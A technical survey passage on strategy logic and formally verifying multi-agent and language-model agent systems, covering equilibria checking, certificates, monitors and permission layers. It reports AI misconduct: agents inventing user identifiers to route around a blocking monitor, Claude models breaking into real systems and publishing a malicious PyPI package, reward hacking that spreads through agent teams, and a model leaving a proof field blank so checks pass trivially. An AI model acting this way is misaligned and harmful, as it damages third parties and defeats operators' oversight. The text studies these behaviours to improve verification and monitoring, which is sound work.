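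Suppose that in the original ledger example, the worker pauses once and then goes, while the auditor checks ledgers 1 and 2 in turn. Each of their strategies is a machine with two memory states, and the system has three states, giving 12 combinations, six of them reachable. Only the outside agent still has a choice. At the second step, the worker goes and the auditor checks ledger 2, so if the outside agent writes to ledger 1, the system moves to "missed". An ordinary LTL checker finds this run and prints it as a counterexample to F done.

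The LTL checker needs no strategy quantifiers because the machines encoding the team's strategies replace "there exist strategies for the team", and "for all strategies of the outsiders" means the same as "on all remaining runs", which an LTL check already covers. An LTL check takes time singly exponential in the length of the goal, whereas ATL* takes doubly exponential time. The combined model can still be large because the numbers of memory states in the machines multiply, but a checker can explore the combinations without storing them all, so polynomial memory is enough.

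Supplying strategies helps even more when agents see only part of the system. No algorithm can always decide whether two teammates with separate views have winning strategies. But if each teammate's machine takes only that teammate's observations as input, the strategies are uniform by construction, and the same LTL check as before applies.

A proposed Nash equilibrium takes at most one such check per agent:

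1. Run all the machines together. This gives a single run, which eventually repeats, and shows which agents achieve their goals.
2. For each agent that fails, remove its machine and let it act freely. Check that its goal fails on every run that is now possible.

An agent that already achieves its goal can't gain by changing its strategy, so only the agents that fail need to be checked. In the ledger example with two auditors, suppose the worker goes at once, the auditors check different ledgers and the outside agent writes to ledger 2. The system reaches "done", so only the outside agent fails. If its machine is removed so that it can choose freely, both of its possible writes still lead to "done". It therefore can't gain by deviating either, and the strategies form an equilibrium.

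The test for collusion removes the machines of a whole group. Under the strict definition, only groups of exactly k agents need testing, because a larger group can always copy what a smaller one does. With ten agents and k = 3, that means 120 checks. In the example, removing the machines of the outside agent and the second auditor allows a run that ends in "missed", so the strategies fail the test for k = 2.

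Operators may not know every detail of how their agents behave. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) defines a version of the problem in which the machine leaves some choices open, and the checker must decide whether every way of making them gives an equilibrium.

How much supplying strategies helps depends on the goals and on whether agents act at random. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) shows that if agents maximise their long-run average payoff, even deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete. LTL model checking is also PSPACE-complete, so supplying an equilibrium does not lower the worst-case complexity.

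Rajasekaran and Vardi's *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) studies games with a fixed number of steps in which both the agents and the system may act at random. Each agent's only goal is to reach one of a given set of states. Checking whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete. Computing an equilibrium from scratch, by working backwards from the last step, also takes exponential time, so being given the strategies doesn't avoid exponential time in the worst case. In a deterministic system, one run is enough to show that an agent gains by deviating, but with randomness the checker has to calculate the deviating agent's best chance of success by working through the steps in sequence.

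A subgame-perfect equilibrium is easier to check, even though it must meet the stronger requirement of remaining an equilibrium after every possible history. Rajasekaran and Vardi show that the check takes only polynomial memory, because the work splits into parts that can run in parallel.

### What supplied strategies leave open

A supplied strategy replaces only a "there exists" at the start of a sentence. In ∃w ∀z ∃y (…) F done, where w, z and y are the strategies of the worker, the outside agent and the auditor, the operator can supply "go at once" for w. The checker still has to decide whether the auditor has a response to every z. If a sentence has five alternations, filling in the first block leaves four, so the general upper bound falls from six exponentials to five.

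For sentences with one goal, the operator can also supply a response rule for y, such as "check the ledger that z is writing to now". The rule can be a finite-state machine that reads the moves of the earlier-quantified strategies, so an LTL check is again enough. This may not work with several goals. In the sentence about two reviewers and a dispatcher, reviewer 2 has to copy a verdict that reviewer 1 may never give in the current run. The response therefore has to take reviewer 1's whole strategy as input, and tree automata are the general method for handling such responses.

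Negative answers are harder to get from supplied strategies. The counterexample above shows that one pair of machines fails, but another pair might succeed. To show that no pair works, somebody has to supply a response for the other side. In the ledger example, the response is "write to whichever ledger the auditor is not checking". Every false one-goal sentence has such a response, because either Exists or Forall can win the corresponding game. With several goals, the response may again need information from runs that never take place.

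### A useful tool for another non-elementary logic

When Mogavero and colleagues argue that SL could be practical, they cite work on MONA, a tool for monadic second-order logic. *MONA Implementation Secrets* (Klarlund, Møller and Schwartzbach, 2000) describes six years of its development. MONA handles two logics: WS1S, whose formulas describe finite sets of natural numbers, such as the steps at which a signal is on, and WS2S, whose formulas describe trees. WS1S is closely related to QPTL, the logic used to prove the lower bound for SL. Deciding whether a WS1S formula is true is non-elementary, and for many years people assumed that this ruled out a useful tool.

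Klarlund and colleagues tested MONA on twelve formulas from its users. These are six of them, with times on a 296 MHz computer with 1 GB of memory:

| What the formula describes | Formula size | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| an 8-bit adder circuit gives the same results as a standard one | 5 KB | 140 seconds | 116 MB |
| part of a theory of natural language | 14 KB | 136 seconds | 518 MB |
| a C program correctly deletes a node from a search tree | 19 KB | 30 seconds | 5 MB |
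| the grammar of HTML 3.0, with ten further conditions | 39 KB | 137 seconds | 208 MB |
| a sliding-window network protocol is correct | 64 KB | 40 seconds | 59 MB |
| Szymanski's algorithm for sharing a resource | 144 KB | 21 seconds | 9 MB |

The longest formula was one of the quicker ones to check, so length is a poor guide to the time needed. The checks also helped the people who wrote the formulas. For example, the check on natural language uncovered mistakes in the original theory.

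MONA works much like the general algorithm for SL, and each quantifier can make its automata exponentially larger. Several techniques usually prevent this growth:

- **Minimisation.** After every "and" and every quantifier, MONA replaces the automaton with the smallest equivalent one. When it minimised only after quantifiers, or only at the end, none of the twelve formulas finished.
- **Compact transitions.** MONA stores transitions as BDDs. For one circuit, ordinary tables would have needed about 2.8 × 10²¹ entries.
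- **Reuse.** MONA builds the automaton for a repeated subformula only once. Without this, five of the twelve formulas failed.
- **Rewriting.** Before building automata, MONA simplifies the formula and removes quantifiers where it can. For a program that reverses a list, it did so 318 times.

Klarlund and colleagues add that the high complexity is partly a benefit, because a short WS1S formula can describe an automaton too large to write out feasibly in any other way. MONA is useful for problems that are too complicated to describe by other means but small enough to compute.

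MONA therefore shows that a non-elementary lower bound doesn't rule out a practical tool. It is weaker evidence that SL will have one, because MONA's most important technique doesn't carry over. MONA's automata read finite strings or finite trees, and each has a unique smallest deterministic version that is easy to compute. The automata for SL read infinite trees, and many have no deterministic version. Negation is also simpler in MONA, where it only swaps accepting and rejecting states, whereas in SL it generally leads to another conversion.

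A checker for full SL would need other ways to keep its automata small. The benchmarks also do not list the number of alternations in each formula, so they do not show how MONA's running time depends on it.

### A language model that proposes strategies

If checking a strategy is easy and finding one is hard, AI can do the search. Aruta and colleagues tested this in June 2026 for NatATL, the logic in which a team's strategies are short lists of rules. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the system and the requirement and proposes a list of rules for each team member. The checker VITAMIN accepts the proposal only if it achieves the goal whatever the other agents do. If the proposal fails, the model gets an explanation and may try again.

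They built a set of 4,211 problems. Five experts wrote the first ones by hand, and a program produced variants by renaming agents, changing transitions or altering the size limit. On 1,411 of the problems, the results were:

- in 41 cases, the model proposed a strategy that the checker rejected;
- in 72 cases, the model produced no valid strategy although an ATL check showed that the team could win if its strategies could be of any size;
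- in the remaining 1,298 cases, or 92%, the outcome counted as correct.

The 92% includes problems for which the model correctly proposed no strategy, so it is not the rate at which the model found strategies. It also leaves out 51 problems on which the model's output could not be parsed, mostly because it exceeded the length limit. Counting those as failures gives 89%. Some of the 72 failures may not be errors, since a team that can win with a complicated strategy may have no short winning strategy. Many problems are variants of one another, so the results provide less evidence than the same number of independent problems would.

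None of these errors can produce a false guarantee, because every accepted strategy has passed the checker. However, the method can prove only some "no" answers. If the team cannot win even with unrestricted strategies, the ATL check proves it. But if longer strategies can win and no short one can, the method cannot prove that the short ones fail, and someone would still have to search through all of them.

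Aruta and colleagues also compare their method with NatSTV, a tool that searches exhaustively:

| Method | States | Team members | Size limit k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatSTV | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 seconds |
| NatSTV | 12 | 3 | 10 | 313 seconds |
| NatSTV | 14 | 3 | 10 | timed out |
| language model and checker | 6 | 2 | 3 | 70 seconds |
| language model and checker | 20 | 5 | 10 | 120 seconds |
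| language model and checker | 50 | 11 | 100 | 200 seconds |

The language model's advantage on larger problems is real, but the comparison favours it. Raising the limit k gives an exhaustive tool far more candidates to try. With five facts, three connectives and three actions, the bound on the number of candidates for k = 100 has more than 9,000 digits. If anything, raising k makes the problem easier for a language model, because every strategy that was short enough before is still allowed.

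Fifty states is also a small system. The language model has to read the whole list of states and transitions, so its context window and the graphics card's memory limit how large the system can be. The tests covered only rules that refer to the current state. Qwen3-32B is a small open model, and stronger models would probably find more strategies without any change to the checker.

### Proofs that AI writes

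A machine-checked proof can replace the search through states. Suppose the ledger system has n ledgers and n auditors, and it reaches "done" if the worker goes while some auditor checks the ledger that the outside agent writes to. The team can guarantee "done" for every n by having the worker go at once and each auditor check the ledger with its own number. This argument takes one sentence, whereas a model checker has to treat each n separately. For n = 10, the state "running" alone has 200 billion joint actions.

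Writing such proofs for real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. Claude took 239 existing tests, which feed a program many inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned them into theorems stating that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB. The core of the proof assistant Rocq checked each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

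The proofs cover all of the more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs without going through them one by one. AI-written proofs can therefore handle state spaces far too large for exhaustive search. These proofs can also be very long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude took 11 days to write a complete machine-checked proof of that theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

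The software proofs each concerned one single-threaded program, and no theorem had the form "these agents have strategies such that". The closest counterpart in SL is a guarantee with supplied strategies, where the program is the strategy and the input is whatever the outsiders do. The results make it plausible that AI could prove such guarantees for teams of programs, but they are not evidence about sentences with several quantifier alternations. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification and the model becomes the difficult part of verification.

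### Why some true sentences have no short proof

Supplied strategies, machine-checked proofs and the output of a language model are all certificates, meaning data that lets a checker confirm that a sentence is true. The lower bound for SL limits how short certificates can be, no matter how they are found.

Let n be the combined length of the system and the sentence. Suppose that every true sentence had a certificate of at most E(n) bits, which a checker could verify in time V(n), where E and V are towers of exponentials of fixed height. A program could then try every string of up to E(n) bits. There are fewer than 2^(E(n) + 1) of these, so the program would finish in time of the order of

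2^(E(n) + 1) · V(n).

If any string passed, the sentence would be true, and if none did, it would be false. The search time is bounded by a tower of fixed height, so the program would decide SL in elementary time, which the lower bound rules out. Therefore, for any tower of fixed height, some true sentences have no certificate whose length and checking time both stay within that bound. A proof assistant may accept a short proof that requires a long calculation, but then checking the proof takes too long.

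Better AI does not change this. It can find a certificate without trying all the strings, but only if one exists.

A similar argument applies to ordinary team guarantees in ATL*. If finite-state machines of polynomial size could enforce every true guarantee, a checker could try them all in polynomial memory. That would put the problem in PSPACE, which is impossible because it is 2EXPTIME-complete. So for any polynomial bound on machine size, some true guarantees need larger machines.

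Neither argument rules out short certificates for useful sentences. In the ledger with two auditors, three machines with one memory state each can certify the guarantee. A team has to run its strategies on real computers, so an operator loses little by being unable to verify strategies that are too large to store.

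## Can a deployment of language-model agents be modelled faithfully?

A certificate proves that a sentence is true of a model. Suppose the sentence is a guarantee, such as "the team has strategies that achieve the goal, whatever outsiders do". It also holds for the running system if four further conditions are met:

- The team's agents can really take the actions in their strategies, and the actions have the effects that the model gives them.
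- The model includes everything that outsiders, tools and the environment can do.
- The basic facts mean what the operator thinks they mean, so that the work really is done in a state labelled "done".
- The deployed agents follow the strategies.

In the ledger example with two auditors, the team can guarantee "done" because the auditors can cover both ledgers. If the outside agent can also write to a third ledger that nobody put in the model, the proof is still correct for the model, but the real system can end in "missed". Including a third ledger that doesn't exist is less dangerous, because the checker then reports a failure that could never happen. It is therefore safer to give outsiders too many actions in the model than too few, and to give the team only actions it certainly has.

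### What agents can do and what they will do

A strategy in SL can be any function from histories to actions, so ∃x φ may be true even if no trained agent would follow a strategy that makes φ true.

An auction experiment in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* shows how much an agent's behaviour can differ from what it is able to do. Three agents submit sealed bids for an item, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Under these rules, bidding one's true value is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do. One small model, Llama 4 Scout, made a truthful winning bid in all 30 trials. Another, Llama 3.1 8B, did so in only one of 30, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100 for an item worth 90 to the bidder. Any strategic sentence about the auction has the same truth value for both models, because the rules and the available bids are the same. Checking who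 won would not have revealed the difference either, because the item went to the right bidder in every trial.

In another task from the same experiments, three agents had to agree on who would do which of five jobs. They had strategies that lead to agreement, since all three could accept the first proposal, but they succeeded in only one of 24 trials. The strict message format and the limit of six rounds may explain part of this, but there are no transcripts to check.

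The universal quantifier has the opposite problem, because it can include opponents that could not exist. Suppose a tool requires a 128-bit key. One of the outsider's strategies is to enter the correct key at the first attempt, so in a literal model the outsider can get in. No real attacker could rely on this strategy without knowing the key. The usual solution is to leave successful guesses out of the model, which replaces a tiny probability with zero.

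To find out what agents will do, an operator could treat the trained model as a supplied strategy and check it, but a language model with a long context has far too many possible memory states for an exhaustive check. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) instead builds a model of the agent from observation. It monitors the agent's inputs and outputs, converts them into events, and estimates how likely each event is to follow another. While the agent runs, a probabilistic model checker uses these estimates to calculate, for example, the probability that the agent will fail.

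A learned model of this kind describes what an agent has done so far. If 300 independent runs contain no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the agent keeps facing the same kinds of situations.

### How current work models language-model agents

Most verification work on language-model agents does not use strategic logics. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such agents. Only two of the verification studies concern multi-agent systems, and both combine the whole system into a single automaton. Neither uses ATL, ATL* or a game-theoretic concept such as equilibrium. One of the two, by Lim and colleagues, checks how a language model divides tasks among manufacturing robots. The other is *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026), although its formal model covers only one agent.

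A single automaton is enough to check properties that must hold whatever the agents do, because every combination of their choices is one of its runs. But it does not record who makes each choice. If the outside agent belonged to the team, the team could guarantee "done", yet the automaton for the ledger would be the same.

Fang treats the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle". The surrounding software defines a finite-state machine with states such as "waiting for a human" and "tool in use". Wherever the language model has a choice, the machine has several possible transitions, and the checker has to consider all of them, so nobody needs to understand how the language model chooses. In SL terms, the language model's strategy is universally quantified, like an outsider's.

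Someone still has to decide which states to distinguish. The test agent in AgentVerify has about 120 states, which Fang defined by hand according to the type of operation and the tool or memory involved. A model needs enough states to express the property, but few enough to keep the check from becoming too large. Some labels are also hard to define. One of AgentVerify's 23 formula templates requires that the agent never give a human a deceptive answer. The formula is short, but a checker can use it only if some other program can recognise deception.

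Fang's experiments check recorded runs instead of all the choices open to the model, so they do not test the full approach. In 15 synthetic scenarios, analysing the complete recordings afterwards was 87% accurate, compared with 80% for simple conditions on individual actions, a difference that was not statistically significant. AgentVerify's live monitor was only 7% accurate, because many violations were spread over more steps than its time limits covered.

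*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) also uses recorded runs to look for faults in how several agents access shared data. Khan places AgentVerify in the tradition of MCMAS, which can check ATL, but AgentVerify uses only temporal logic.

*Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk, 2023) is an earlier application of strategic logic to AI components. It models a ring of AI modules that gather data, train local models and pass them on. An attacker may intercept these models or lie about the quality of its own. One ATL* formula expresses that the attacker can keep the quality of every module's model at or below a given level whenever the modules have shared their models. The attackers and the honest modules are small automata written by hand, and "learning" consists of changing a few counters. Exact checking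 was still infeasible, so Kurpiewski and colleagues used an approximation for agents without memory, and they call their results preliminary.

Language models can also write the formal models. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates a plan into a state graph and an LTL formula for a model checker. According to Dantas and colleagues, GPT-5 achieved an F1 score of 96.3% at classifying whether plans met their requirements, but nobody verified that the state graphs had the same meaning as the plans. In an older benchmark that they cite, GPT-4o wrote formal planning problems that were syntactically valid 96.1% of the time but correct only 24.8%. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones are hard to find because a new domain has no correct version to compare with and a checker accepts any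 syntactically valid input.

### Checking actions as they happen

Checking each action at run time avoids having to predict what the agent will do. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, a program sits between the negotiating agents and inspects every message before delivery. Some of its rules are:

- the turn number goes up by one with each offer;
- nobody can change the deadline;
- only the auctioneer sees a bid before the auction closes;
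- a revealed bid matches the sealed one.

If a message breaks a rule, the program returns it to the sender. Two small models reached agreement in every bargaining trial under the structured protocol, with or without these checks. But the checks made outcome quality more consistent, reducing its standard deviation from 0.152 to 0.083 for one model and from 0.066 to 0.058 for the other.

The program cannot check whether a bid is truthful, because it has no information about what the item is worth to the bidder. It also has access only to the messages sent so far, so it may let through a permitted message that leaves the agents with no way to reach a good result.

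Blocking actions can also leave an agent stuck. Dantas and colleagues describe *The Verifier Tax* by Sah and colleagues, in which two open-weight models handled customer transactions under a monitor. The monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When blocked, the agents often invented user identifiers to try another route. This is a single study of fairly weak models, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of its result as very low.

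The outcome also depends on what happens after a violation. Dantas and colleagues report that Agent-C, a tool by Kamath and colleagues, makes the language model generate a permitted action instead of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### A permission layer modelled exactly

A monitor provides a guarantee only if its software always works correctly. That software is ordinary code, so a verifier can model it exactly and assume that the language models may attempt any action.

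Suppose a worker agent can request a payment and a reviewer agent can approve it. Both are language models, and they act at the same time. Neither has direct access to the bank. Instead, they send their actions to a permission layer, which follows these rules:

| State | Worker's action | Reviewer's action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | request | anything | pending |
| idle | pay or wait | anything | idle |
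| pending | anything | approve | approved |
| pending | anything | wait | pending |
| approved | pay | anything | paid |
| approved | request or wait | anything | approved |
| paid | anything | anything | paid |

If the worker tries to pay before approval, the layer ignores the attempt. Let w be the worker's strategy, r the reviewer's, and B the bindings (worker, w)(reviewer, r). Starting from "idle", we get:

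| Requirement | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No payment comes before approval | ∀w ∀r B ¬(¬approved U paid) | true |
| The two agents can complete a payment | ∃w ∃r B F paid | true |
| The two agents will complete a payment | ∀w ∀r B F paid | false |
| The reviewer can prevent payment | ∃r ∀w B G ¬paid | true |

The guarantee in the first row depends only on the layer. It holds whether the agents are competent, confused or hostile, even if they work together against the operator. It also covers agents that see only part of the system, because the formula quantifies over all strategies, including theirs. Random sampling doesn't matter either, because for any sequence of sampled actions, some deterministic strategy would produce the same sequence. Partial views and randomness therefore do not make this check undecidable. The formula has no alternation, so an ordinary LTL checker can process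 it.

Task completion is not guaranteed. The second formula shows that the layer doesn't make payment impossible, but the third is false because the worker may never send a request. The operator could assume that the worker eventually requests and pays and that the reviewer eventually approves, but these are assumptions about trained behaviour, and the layer cannot enforce them.

The last row is a safety property, but a reviewer that never approves anything satisfies it by preventing every payment. The deployed reviewer may still approve a fraudulent request if the worker writes a persuasive justification. To rule out harm when the agents may deceive or collude with each other, the operator needs a formula that universally quantifies both strategies.

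The layer can enforce a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients, but it cannot verify that an invoice is genuine or that the reviewer has read it. It also has to identify who sent each action. If the worker can use the reviewer's login, an action recorded as "approved" may not have come from the reviewer.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove guarantees of this kind for real software. They represent the language model as a procedure with no content that may return any action of the permitted types. They then describe the software in two ways, as an abstract machine that contains the policy and as a more detailed machine that follows the implementation. The proof has three parts:

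1. The starting states of the two machines match.
2. For every step of the detailed machine, the abstract machine has a matching step with the same action.
3. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the matching detailed step.

Because every abstract step obeys the policy, induction shows that every step of the detailed machine does too. Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. Their policy lets agents read files only inside a workspace, call only listed tools and take only a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the proof checker Dafny verified each path in under three seconds.

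This guarantee holds only if every effect on the outside world goes through the layer. Moon and Varshney point out that it no longer holds if the permitted actions include a general command shell. In the payment example, a worker with a shell might log in to the bank's website and pay directly. The real system would then have a transition from "idle" to "paid" that the model lacks. Their proof also leaves out timing, simultaneous processes and faults in the hardware or operating system, so they recommend running the agent in a sandbox as well.

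A proof can also be correct without showing that a program is safe. In one test, the standard template had no field for the sensitive action that the program performed, and a language model with access to the source code left the nearest available field blank. The safety condition then applied to an empty list, so it was trivially true and every automatic check passed.

### When assumptions about the environment fail

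*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the environment was not what everyone thought. Claude models were doing hacking exercises, and their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models broke into real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

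A formal model based on the description of these exercises would have had no transition from the test environment to the internet. In that model, "whatever the agent does, it never reaches an outside system" would have been true and easy to prove. A more expressive logic or a faster checker would not have revealed the missing transition. Trying to open an outside connection before each run would have directly tested the assumption that the test environment was isolated.

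Finding out afterwards is harder. Anthropic identified three of the incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 runs. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

The incidents also show how hard it is to model what an agent will do. One internal model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually continued. The single recorded run was therefore a poor guide to the model's behaviour. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, partly because the models stated before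 acting that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness can depend on the same false assumption. Anthropic found that such a monitor would have missed the PyPI case, because the reasoning led it to treat the situation as having no real stakes. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably in tests.

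### Cheating that spreads through a team

A coalition formula requires a fixed division between the team and everyone else. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that an agent's behaviour can change with what its teammates do. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that a program could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Among agents running the model GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In a team with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated once the record showed a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

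In SL, an agent that acts differently after a teammate cheats is still following the same strategy, because a strategy is a function from histories to actions. Tests of a single agent don't include histories in which a teammate has cheated, so a model learned from those tests would leave out the agent's response to cheating, which is the behaviour that matters most.

An operator can allow for some unreliable teammates. Using the notation from the collusion requirement, where members of group C switch to arbitrary alternatives, the formula is

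∃x₁ … ∃xₙ ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ ⋀ B[C] ψ, for every group C of exactly k agents.

The formula is true if the team has one set of strategies that achieves ψ no matter which k members abandon theirs. It has only one alternation, like the collusion formula. Choosing k is harder. If each of ten agents cheated independently with a probability of 7%, more than three would cheat in about 0.4% of runs, so k = 3 might seem enough. If the probability were 94%, more than nine would cheat on average.

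Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. In networks of 256 agents with a single planted cheater, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, even though no submission was labelled "accepted". Warnings from honest agents kept the share to 12%.

These rates depend heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments still show that anyone who puts an agent in the coalition is making an assumption about its behaviour, and that other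 agents can undermine that assumption. The payment layer's first guarantee does not need this assumption, because it places no agent in the coalition.

### Systems that change

Even a faithful model goes out of date when the operator adds a tool, changes a permission or installs a new language model. Galimullin and colleagues point out that current strategic logics describe fixed systems. In their example, Anna and Brita exchange assets through a contract. In the original version, Anna can guarantee that the exchange happens once both have deposited their assets. An upgrade then lets either of them reject the exchange. Anna loses her guarantee because Brita can now always reject, even though the upgrade looks like an added protection.

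They propose adding updates to the language. If φ is Anna's guarantee, then

[add_reject] ¬φ

is true in the original system if φ is false after the upgrade. For one known update, an operator can already get the same answer by changing the model and running the checker again. The notation would let a program make the change automatically and apply the same update to different models. A formula could also quantify over updates, for example to require that no permitted upgrade ever makes the system unsafe.

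Galimullin and colleagues present this as a research agenda. Earlier logics cover particular kinds of change, such as rules that prohibit certain actions or an attacker that disables transitions. A general logic would still need suitable update operators, methods for finding an update that repairs a faulty system, and software. Quantifying over updates may be computationally demanding or impossible to automate. In a related family of logics about knowledge, it makes even some simple cases undecidable.

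Updates of this kind can represent a new tool, because a tool adds actions and transitions. But replacing the language model behind an agent may leave the structure unchanged, since the new model can send the same messages and call the same tools. In the payment example, the rule that no payment comes before approval would still hold after the replacement and would not need to be checked again, but the agents might no longer tend to finish the task. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* warns of the same problem in auctions, where replacing one model with another can change how truthfully agents bid without any visible change in the protocol.
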